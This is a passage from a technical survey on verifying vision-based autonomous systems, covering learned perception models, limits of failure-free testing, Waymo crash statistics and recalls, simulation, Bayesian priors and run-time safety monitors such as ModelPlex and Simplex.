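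The world models do better than the GANs in every row of the table, and they use far fewer parameters in the braking problem. But the only complete verification result, for grayscale braking, uses the generator with the lowest structural similarity in the table. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the road scene but lose its structure.

Even a much better score would not establish soundness, because the scores are averages and each compares a frame with a single generated picture. The abstraction is sound only if every command the controller could issue in response to a real frame is among those it can issue in response to the generated pictures.

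An engineer could test this condition directly by checking whether the command resulting from each recorded frame lies within the range the verifier calculated. If all 50 drives passed, she could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5.8 per cent of new drives in the same simulator would contain a command outside that range.

Allowing for pixel noise would not solve the problem with current tools. The colour world model's pixel error is 0.118 of the full range, or about 30/255, so the noise allowance would have to be roughly that large. In the verification competition, the tools did not prove robustness for most pictures even with changes of only 8/255.

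### Pictures calculated from geometry

For some objects, engineers can calculate what the camera will see instead of learning it from data. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does this for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. The object's shape and the camera's focal length and resolution determine which pixels the object covers from any viewpoint, so the image generator needs no training. The paper uses this generator to train a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation with a guaranteed limit on the error.

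The guarantee requires the whole sign to be in view and clearly different viewpoints to produce different pictures. It also requires the real black-and-white picture to differ from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. These assumptions are specific enough for an engineer to examine, as she would examine a formula for the brakes. The method does not extend to pedestrians, because they have no fixed shape.

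### Limits on the perception error

Another approach leaves the images out of the model and describes only the errors in the perception software's output. A perception contract is a limit on those errors that is strict enough to prove the closed loop safe, like the 4 metres in the braking example. A verifier shows that the loop is safe if the network's errors stay within the limit, and someone has to show separately that they do.

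Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, construct such limits for a simulated electric vehicle that keeps to its lane. A large network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in pictures of 512 by 256 pixels. Further software turns them into the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. Hsieh and colleagues divide the positions and headings into as many as 160 cells and treat each cell in three steps:

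1. Run the perception software on pictures whose true position and heading are known, and fit a linear formula for its typical estimate. This captures any systematic bias.
2. Calculate how far an estimate can be from the typical one before the controller's response could violate the requirement at the next step. This distance is the radius of a circle of safe estimates.
3. Take new pictures and count how many estimates fall inside the circle. The share that do is the precision for that cell.

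The first two steps make the loop safe by construction if every estimate falls inside its circle. A program checker confirmed this for the controller's code. The size of the circle comes from the safety requirement, not from observed errors, so the proof does not depend on how accurate LaneNet is. The third step measures how often LaneNet's estimates fall inside their circles.

Precision exceeded 90 per cent in several of the smallest cells, but it was close to zero around the centre of the lane, where the car is safest. The requirement was that the car's combined error in position and angle never grow. If that error is almost zero, nearly any mistake in perception increases it, so the circle of safe estimates is tiny. When Hsieh and colleagues required only that the error stay below a fixed limit, precision no longer dropped in the centre. It remained low where the car is in danger, near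 the edge of the lane and pointing outwards. Precision was higher in tests on two-lane roads alone than on a mixture of two, four and six lanes. A simulated farm robot that drives between rows of corn or tobacco gave similar results.

With at least 300 pictures per cell, the true precision for any single cell is no more than 0.062 below the measured value, with 90 per cent confidence. The same confidence for all 160 cells at once requires a margin of about 0.11, so a measured precision of 90 per cent would support only a claim of at least 79 per cent.

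Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading precision as the probability that the system is safe, because the pictures they sampled may not occur in the same proportions on real roads. Precision also applies to single estimates, not to a whole drive. If each estimate independently had a 90 per cent chance of falling inside its circle, and the system made ten estimates a second, the chance that all of them would do so for three seconds would be only about 4 per cent. Most estimates outside the circle would probably do no harm, but the proof does not cover them.

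This method captures less detail than a picture generator, but it leaves a gap people can measure. It never analyses the inside of the perception network, so it works for networks much too large for current verifiers. The relation between the real perception software and its abstraction is still empirical, and Hsieh and colleagues say proving it formally is well beyond available techniques.

### Error rates that depend on the light

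A contract gives no estimate of the risk when the network breaks it. Watson, Alur and colleagues therefore record how often the perception network gives each answer in each state (*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, 2025). A program can then calculate the probability of an accident from these frequencies and the known controller.

The frequencies depend strongly on conditions. TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright pictures but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. A model built from equal numbers of both would use about 73 per cent, which is too low for bright pictures and too high for dark ones. Watson and colleagues build a separate model for each condition and join them in sequence. They can also put an upper bound on the probability of an accident even if the order of the conditions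 is unknown. An expert still has to list the conditions and supply representative pictures for each.

These models draw a new perception error at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the lighting condition. If the network misreads 10 per cent of the images in some state, the chance of ten misreadings in a row there is one in ten billion under the model. But if dirt on the lens causes the misreadings, the real chance could be close to one in ten, because the dirt stays from one frame to the next.

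### A guarantee that allows for a new environment

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, also model the perception errors with probabilities, and they add a check on whether the model fits a new environment. The method has three stages, each with its own probability:

1. **Abstraction, with confidence 1 − *α*.** The engineer divides the states into tiles, places the system in each one and records the perception errors. From the counts she calculates an interval for the probability of each error. Together with the known controller and equations of motion, these intervals form an IMDP, the kind of interval model that other researchers build from noisy recordings of a plant.
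2. **Verification, with success probability 1 − *β*.** A model checker assumes the worst probabilities within the intervals and calculates a lower bound on the chance that a run meets the specification.
3. **Validation, with probability 1 − *γ*.** The engineer collects new data in the environment where she intends to use the system, and calculates how probable it is that the error rates there lie within the intervals.

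The third stage uses Bayesian statistics, which represents uncertainty about a quantity as a probability distribution and updates that distribution with data. In each tile, the engineer starts with a count of one for every possible size of error, so that no size is favoured. If she observes three errors of one size and seven of another, their counts become four and eight. The updated counts define a distribution over the true error rates. She draws many sets of rates from this distribution, and the share of sets that fall within the intervals is the probability that the new environment fits the model in that tile.

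For the original environment, the guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − *α* in the training data, a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − *β*. For the new environment, the same bound holds with probability 1 − *γ* given the new data. Both guarantees separate uncertainty about the model from the chance that a run fails. Suppose *β* is 1 per cent and *γ* is 5 per cent. The engineer can then be 95 per cent sure that at least 99 per cent of runs in the new environment succeed. In the other 5 per cent of cases, the model does not fit and the guarantee gives no bound on how many runs succeed. The overall probability of success is therefore at least about 94 per cent.

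A smaller *α* widens the intervals, so a new environment is more likely to fit within them. But the wider intervals also include worse probabilities for the model checker to use, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success.

#### The mountain car

Peper and colleagues tested the method on the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from a picture with added random noise, and the controller receives the true speed. They divided the states into 1,008 tiles and collected 100 observations in each. The resulting model had about 23,000 transitions and took about five minutes to build. It included every transition they observed in the real system, but they observed only about a fifth of the model's transitions there.

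The specification required the car to reach position 0.45 within 200 steps. The guaranteed probability of success was 99.91 per cent both from position 0.2 with speed 0.07 and from position 0.3 with speed 0.06. Both starting points are close to the goal, and the car is already moving towards it at or near its top speed of 0.07 per step. Under the benchmark's standard equations, it would arrive within four steps even if the controller pushed it backwards the whole way. The guarantee is therefore almost no evidence of whether the perception network is good enough. Peper and colleagues give no guarantee for the usual start at the bottom of the valley, and they describe nonlinear systems like this one as challenging for their method.

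#### Tests with a shifted environment

The researchers tested the response to distribution shift on a simpler simulated system, in which an agent moves towards a point whose position it can only estimate. The guaranteed success probability was 69 per cent from the farthest start and 84 per cent from the nearest one tested. They then added a constant bias to the estimates and applied the third stage to each version.

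| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Probability that the model fits (median over tiles) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, four data sets | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Bias of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| Bias of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

Eight other biases between 2.45 and 3.00 also gave 0 per cent, so the method perfectly separated the shifted environments from the unchanged one. But even the smallest shift in this comparison halved the success rate. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not say with confidence whether these fell outside the model, so the test does not show how well the method recognises a moderate change.

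The reported probability is also weaker than the one in the theorem, which requires the error rates to lie within the intervals in every tile at once. Peper and colleagues report the median over the tiles, because tiles with few observations would otherwise dominate the result. A median of 78 per cent means half the tiles reach at least that figure, but it gives little information about the rest.

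Peper and colleagues describe the lowest value over all tiles as the conservative choice, but even that is too high for the theorem. The method estimates each tile separately, so the probability that all tiles fit is the product of their individual probabilities. If each of the mountain car's 1,008 tiles had a 99 per cent chance of fitting, the chance that all of them did would be about one in 25,000. The first stage has a similar gap, since the algorithm divides *α* among the possible errors within a tile but not among the tiles. An engineer could reduce both problems by collecting more data and by including only the tiles the system is likely to visit. They suggest that future work concentrate validation on such tiles.

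The engineer also has to validate the model before the system goes into use, with data from the place where it will operate. If she collects new pictures in a foggy town, *γ* can show that a model built from pictures taken in sunshine does not fit there. But *γ* stays the same if the fog arrives after she has finished collecting, even though the guarantee no longer applies.

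## What testing and operating experience can show

Testing a finished car on public roads doesn't require a model of its camera, its brakes or the other drivers, because the test includes the real ones. Engineers therefore don't have to ask whether an abstraction fits the real system, but they do have to ask how much testing is enough. Confirming a very low failure rate would take more testing than anyone can carry out.

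### How long a failure-free test has to be

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the way control software runs. It handles *K* inputs an hour and gets each one wrong with a small probability *p*. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without a failure is then

(1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ ≈ exp(−*λt*), where *λ* = *Kp* is the failure rate per hour.

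As with error-free samples in a PAC guarantee, 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below *λ* requires this chance to be at most 0.01, so

*t* ≥ ln(100)/*λ* ≈ 4.6/*λ*.

| Claim | Confidence | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure in 10,000 uses | 99% | 46,000 uses |
| At most one failure in 10 million hours | 99% | 46 million hours |
| At most one failure in a billion hours | 99% | 4.6 billion hours |

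The last row amounts to about 525,000 years of continuous operation for one system, or 525 years for a thousand copies. The target comes from civil aviation. According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), a system that just meets it still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The target is not unreasonably strict, because an aircraft has many such systems.

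The first row is achievable for a system that acts only in emergencies, such as one that shuts down a reactor, if engineers can reproduce the emergencies realistically. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) later objected, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, to readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible.

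The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those of use, that the system does not change, and that someone notices every failure.

### Fixing faults and duplicating software

Engineers can try to predict a program's reliability from how quickly it improves as they repair faults. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They extended the trend to a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. On that trend, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

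The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later ones take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the expected time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite a study of large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

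Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. If each version is wrong once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them are wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance could be as high as 1 per cent.

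In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. For example, two perception networks are both more likely to miss a pedestrian in dark clothes at night than a pedestrian in daylight. To show that joint failures are rare enough, the engineer would have to test the combined system for as long as a single system.

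### What driverless taxis have shown

For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and found that showing this with 95 per cent confidence requires 275 million miles without a death. The formula gives the same result, since ln(20) divided by the rate is about 275 million miles.

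A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, and a fleet ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. After a single death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Fortune (2016) quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. Paddock's claim was right for deaths but too pessimistic for injuries, which are far more common. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over only 7.1 million miles, in which driverless taxis had 80 per cent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers.

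Those taxis belong to Waymo, which says they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The fleet was adding millions of miles a week, so the total has since passed 275 million. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same counties. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

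| Outcome of the crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The gap is too large for chance to explain, even with only three serious crashes. The upper end of the 95 per cent range for the true average over this distance is 8.8 serious crashes, which is still 85 per cent below the human figure.

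Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers 271.3 million miles too few for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. Even if Waymo's cars had caused none, the result would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence that their rate is lower. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it is a poor match for city streets.

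The size of Waymo's measured advantage over human drivers depends partly on how its researchers adjusted the human crash rates. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, analysed 127 million driverless miles and adjusted the human rates for hour and day as well as place. Human drivers with Waymo's mixture of places and times would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in those counties, because the taxis work in dense areas and late at night. Waymo had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than this higher benchmark. Compared with the unadjusted human rate, the reduction would still be about 69 per cent, even using the larger factor. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted Waymo's new studies of time and location after peer review.

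IIHS, the insurers' research institute, independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute's researchers read the crash reports that companies filed with the US regulator from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 per cent less frequent.

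The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. Waymo itself reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting may explain part of the difference.

Driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by about as much as injury crashes. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had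 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have on the same city streets. They don't show that the cars come close to aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 13.6 million hours. Even if the cars had never failed, that record would be about 340 times too short to support such a rate.

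### New software, new roads and rare events

Waymo's total combines miles driven with many versions of its software. The company explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for each to draw firm conclusions, and it assesses every new release separately before using it. The pooled record shows how the service has performed so far, but its cars may later run software that was not used for any of those miles.

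A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no limit to how much worse that fault might make the system. They conclude that engineers can gain high confidence in a repair only by running the new version for a long time without a failure. Waymo would need to drive a new version about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show with 95 per cent confidence, from those miles alone, that it causes serious injuries no more often than human drivers do. At five million miles a week, that would take about three weeks. The same test for deaths would take more than a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

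NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether a Waymo update adequately fixed how its cars respond to stopped school buses. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA opened its first inquiry in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. NHTSA opened the current inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

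NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed. The incident count doesn't account for how much the cars drove near school buses, which may have increased after the update. Waymo reports no citations since March. Still, the update did not end the incidents, and a fleet can repeatedly endanger children in this way while keeping an excellent crash record. The incidents would be hard to find in crash statistics because Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

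Waymo issued another recall in June 2026, covering almost 4,000 cars whose software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that cars in San Francisco and Phoenix had driven into closed zones. Waymo's cars had driven more than 80 million miles without a driver in each of those areas by the end of that month, but the crash comparison covers only surface streets, and those miles could not show how the cars would respond to a closed freeway ramp. According to NHTSA, every recalled car had the fault. Unlike a human driver's mistake, a gap in shared software affects the whole fleet at once.

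The comparison also provides little evidence about driving in snow, because its cities get almost none. Pooling the cities' data makes a problem in a new city hard to notice. Atlanta contributed 8.6 million of the 271.3 million miles and about seven of the 183 injury crashes. If Atlanta's injury crash rate had been twice as high, the overall rate would have risen by only 4 per cent.

### Simulated miles

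Simulation can supply miles much faster. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulated system at 100 times real speed, they would complete 4.6 billion hours in about six months. But a simulator is an abstraction, partly written by hand and often partly learned from data, so the engineer must still ask whether it covers what the real system can do. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that when faster computers make enough testing possible, doubt remains about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each result is correct.

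*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic. It estimated 0.00416 crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles, about 2,000 times its figure for an average human driver. The planner received the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by perception errors. The estimate also depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. If they are more reckless than real drivers, the planner may be safer than it appears.

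A rate this high is easy to check on real roads. If the same software drove 720 miles on comparable real roads without a crash, the engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the simulator's figure was too high. If a simulator predicted one death in 100 million miles, the same check would take 300 million real miles without a death. Engineers can therefore measure the gap between a simulator and the road where failures are common, but they have to extrapolate where failures are rare. Butler and Finelli similarly warned that a reliability model's accuracy at moderate failure rates is little reason to trust it at very low ones.

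Waymo has also used simulation to study deaths, because it has driven too few real miles to study them directly. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is useful evidence about crashes that human drivers have already had, but not about new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

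Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that engineers estimate the probability that an assumption behind their tests holds and, to be cautious, count every violation as a failure. If an engineer is 99 per cent sure that her simulator includes every hazard that matters, she cannot justify more than 99 per cent confidence in the result from simulated miles alone, however many she runs.

### Using prior evidence to shorten the test

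Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them count that knowledge. In the version that Littlewood and Strigini use, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the engineer's belief about the failure rate before the test. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))ᵃ.

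Setting *a* to 1 and *b* to 0 to represent complete ignorance gives a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) that a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the engineer has to test the system for a billion hours without a failure.

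When *a* is 1, *b* has the same effect as *b* hours of failure-free operation before the test. Suppose the engineer can test for 1,000 hours and wants to show that the system has an even chance of running another million hours without failure. She needs *b* to be 999,000, which means she must believe before testing that the chance of surviving a million hours is already almost even.

Evidence for such a belief might come from earlier products developed by the same method. If all *n* of them met their targets, and the engineer had no opinion about the method beforehand, the probability that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes the probability is 92 per cent, and reaching 99.9 per cent takes 998 successes. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no good measure of similarity for software.

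Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous faults supports a stronger conclusion from testing than prior confidence that its failure rate is low. Suppose the engineer is 99 per cent sure before the test that the system has no such faults. If it does have them, let *x* be its chance of surviving the test. Its chance of surviving the test and then failing during an equally long period of use is *x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than a quarter. Since she gives faults only a 1 per cent chance, once the system has passed the test, its probability of failing in that period is at most about 0.25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if she had started from complete ignorance.

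A proof can support this kind of belief. Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs and good development practice are evidence that faults are absent, not evidence for any particular failure rate. In 2011 they regretted that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Without such records, a figure of 99 per cent is hard to justify.

For a car verified with a learned model of its camera, the engineer's belief must also account for the chance that the model covers what happens on real roads. To estimate that chance from experience, she would need, by the same formula, 98 earlier models of the same kind that had all turned out to be sound.

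## Checking the model while the system runs

An engineer who cannot show in advance that a model covers every real road can still check the model as the car drives. Soundness requires the model to cover every step the real system could take. A safety argument about one trip only requires it to cover the steps the car actually takes, which sensors can measure. A run-time monitor is a program that compares each measured step with the model and starts a safe action, called the fallback, when the two disagree.

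A monitor measures each step only after it has happened, so it would detect the valve problem in the faulty tank only once the level was in the unsafe cell. A useful monitor must also limit what can happen before its next check.

### A formula that tests each step

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from a verified model. Their example is a water tank that holds at most *m* litres. At least every *ε* seconds, a controller measures the level *x* and sets the net flow *f*, which is negative when the tank drains. It may choose any flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next measurement:

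−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*.

They prove that the level in this model always stays between 0 and *m*, whichever permitted flows the controller chooses. The controller can therefore use any method to choose them, including a neural network.

The monitor has to decide whether some run of the model leads from the previous measured state to the current one. That question involves loops, free choices and differential equations, so it is too slow to answer while the system runs. A theorem prover therefore turns it into simple arithmetic beforehand, and proves that any step that passes the arithmetic test is one the model allows. If *t* is the time since the last measurement, the test for the tank is:

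- the flow was permitted: −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − previous *x*)/*ε*
- the level changed as predicted: new *x* = previous *x* + *f t*
- neither level is negative, and *t* is between 0 and *ε*.

In practice the second line needs some tolerance, because the model leaves out small effects such as the influence of the water level on the flow.

Mitsch and Platzer use three monitors, because the simpler check of whether the level is below *m* fails only once the tank has overflowed. A controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the valve and replaces a forbidden one with the fallback's command. A model monitor applies the test above to successive measurements. A prediction monitor checks whether a command would still be safe if the tank deviated from the model by up to a stated amount before the next check.

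Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level is 99.5 and the checks are one second apart. The model permits a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second, so the controller monitor would block a command of 0.8. If the controller commands 0.5 while an unknown pipe adds another 0.3, the level after one second is 100.3. The model monitor detects the difference only after the tank has overflowed. A prediction monitor that allowed for an extra inflow of 0.3 would have prevented the overflow by permitting only 0.2.

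The prediction monitor works only if the real system deviates from the model by no more than the stated amount. Mitsch and Platzer say that no guarantee is possible if the real system can be arbitrarily far from the model. The engineer still has to justify a claim about steps that nobody has observed, but the claim is now only about how far the system can deviate from the model in one second.

### Guarding a controller that nobody can verify

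In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the system. A simple, verified controller takes over before the system leaves the states from which the simple controller can still keep it safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be more capable, but it runs the system only while the monitor's conditions hold. The simple controller doesn't have to drive well and may only be able to brake, or to make a drone hover.

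ModelPlex monitors can do the switching in such a system. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), they differ from ordinary Simplex monitors because they come with a proof of correctness and check the whole model, including the physics, as well as the controller's decisions.

Shielding blocks or changes individual commands without necessarily replacing the controller. In reinforcement learning, a shield can remove unsafe actions from the learner's choices during training as well as in use. Fulton and colleagues give such a rule for their car approaching a stop sign. Let *d* be the distance to the sign, *v* the speed, *A* the greatest acceleration, *b* the braking, and *ε* the time until the next decision. If the car accelerates until then, it will be travelling at *v* + *Aε* and will have covered *vε* + *Aε*²/2. It can still stop in time if

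(*v* + *Aε*)² ≤ 2*b*(*d* − *vε* − *Aε*²/2).

The learner may always brake, but it may accelerate only when this condition holds. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s², brakes at 8 m/s² and has half a second between decisions, it must be at least 12.8 metres from the sign to accelerate. If it brakes at only 4 m/s², it must be at least 20.4 metres away.

Training behind a shield does not necessarily make a learner safe. Fulton and colleagues penalised a learner whenever it attempted an action the shield rejected. This reduced its overall performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states.

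### Braking on a wet road

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and its model assumes it can brake at 8 m/s². Under that assumption, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres. A monitor that relies on the model lets the learned controller continue until the obstacle is 25 metres away and then brakes fully, which is too late to stop on the wet road.

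Every observation up to that point fits the model. At a steady speed, the car covers a metre every twentieth of a second whether the road is wet or dry. Gentle braking doesn't reveal the problem either, because a command to slow by 2 metres per second every second has the same effect on both surfaces. The car first deviates from the model when the fallback commands more braking than the wet road allows.

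| Time since braking began | Distance left | Speed predicted | Actual speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 m |
| 0.05 s | 24 m | 19.6 m/s | 19.8 m/s | 49 m |
| 1 s | 7 m | 12 m/s | 16 m/s | 32 m |
| 1.46 s | 0 m | 8.3 m/s | 14.1 m/s | 25 m |

With exact sensors, the monitor detects the mismatch after a single step, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 51 km/h. Faster checking would provide at most one of the 25 extra metres the car needs to stop.

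The engineer could assume braking of 4 from the start, so that the monitor intervenes at 50 metres. On a dry road, the monitor would then override every driver or controller that planned to brake safely between 50 and 25 metres from the obstacle, and unnecessary braking is dangerous too. The lower figure is still an assumption, because on ice that allows braking of only 1, the car would need 200 metres.

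A sensor that detects water on the road would let the monitor use 50 metres in the wet and 25 in the dry. The engineer would then have to show that the sensor's readings predict the grip on road the car has not yet reached.

### What a run-time guarantee assumes

A monitor and its fallback can guarantee safety only if the sensors reveal the state well enough, the alarm comes while a safe action is still possible, and the fallback works as predicted until the danger is over.

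Suppose each reading of the car's speed can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second. The model predicts that full braking reduces the speed by 0.4 in one step, so the monitor has to accept any measured drop between 0.2 and 0.6. On the wet road the true drop is 0.2, and a monitor that compares only consecutive readings might accept every step. Over three steps, the model allows a measured drop between 1.0 and 1.4, while the wet road gives at most 0.8. The monitor may therefore need three steps to detect the mismatch.

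Mitsch and Platzer (2018) extend their method to uncertain sensors and to disturbances such as wheel slip in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*. They explain that a monitor often cannot measure the quantity that determines whether the model is accurate, so it has to infer that quantity from how others change over time.

Some errors do not affect the changes between successive estimates. If a perception network always overestimates the distance to an obstacle by ten metres, its estimates still change by the right amount, so the model monitor does not detect the error. A monitor that relies on the same estimates will also start the fallback ten metres too late. Even a proof that used a perception surrogate in place of the camera does not solve this problem, so the monitor needs an independent measurement of the distance.

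Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what has gone wrong. Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system can always recover from a bad command, because the fallback can replace the command before it takes effect. Their proof for deviations in the physics assumes that the fallback acts from the moment the deviation begins. A monitor detects such a deviation from its effects, and they point out that a physical system cannot undo what has already happened.

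On the wet road, the fallback fails too, because emergency braking relies on the same wrong figure as the monitor. With the corrected figure, the engineer needs the brakes to slow the vehicle by at least 4 metres per second every second for the five seconds it takes to stop. Claiming that they will assumes much less than claiming that a learned model covers everything that can happen on a road, and she can support the claim with tyre tests and a safety margin. But recordings alone cannot establish it either, because it concerns braking that has not happened yet. She could add a second monitor to check the brakes, but that monitor would also need a fallback.

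### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

For camera pictures, engineers often check only whether a new picture resembles the training pictures. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach at the German Aerospace Center. A drone stood in for an air taxi, and a neural network was used to detect people on the landing pad.

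One monitor checked that the network was operating in the conditions it was designed for, known as its operational design domain: a height of 20 to 50 metres, a speed of up to 10 metres per second, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical, and a position inside a permitted area. Another monitor calculated each picture's brightness, colour saturation, variety of grey levels and number of edges, and measured how unusual that combination was compared with the training pictures. The system relied on the network only if all the checks passed.

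Torens and colleagues made 12 flights in October 2022, with mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 pictures. Six of the flights went outside the limits for height, speed or camera angle. On another, three layers of clear tape over the lens blurred the pictures.

The system rejected any picture that was more unusual than a chosen cutoff. A stricter cutoff removes more of the pictures that the network might misread, but makes the detector unavailable more often. The network handled up to 15 pictures a second. At that rate, a cutoff that rejected one ordinary picture in a thousand would produce 54 false alarms an hour. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response to a real problem.

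A detector can also miss a dangerous picture, because the network can misread a picture that resembles its training data. For example, a person in grey clothes on a concrete pad hardly changes the brightness or the number of edges in the whole picture, so the detector may accept it even if the network overlooks the person. A familiar picture also does not confirm the rest of the model. The detector may accept a picture of a wet road because the training data include many wet roads, even though the braking model assumes a dry one.

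Tests can help the engineer choose a cutoff, but Zheng and colleagues warn that testing does not make the cutoff a formal guarantee. They also note that engineers cannot monitor some properties proved at the design stage, because those properties depend on hidden physical states or future behaviour.

### Tests on aircraft

An early demonstration used an aircraft that steers along a runway with the help of a neural network. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents run-time assurance as a way to operate such a system safely even though existing methods could not certify the network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes the design.

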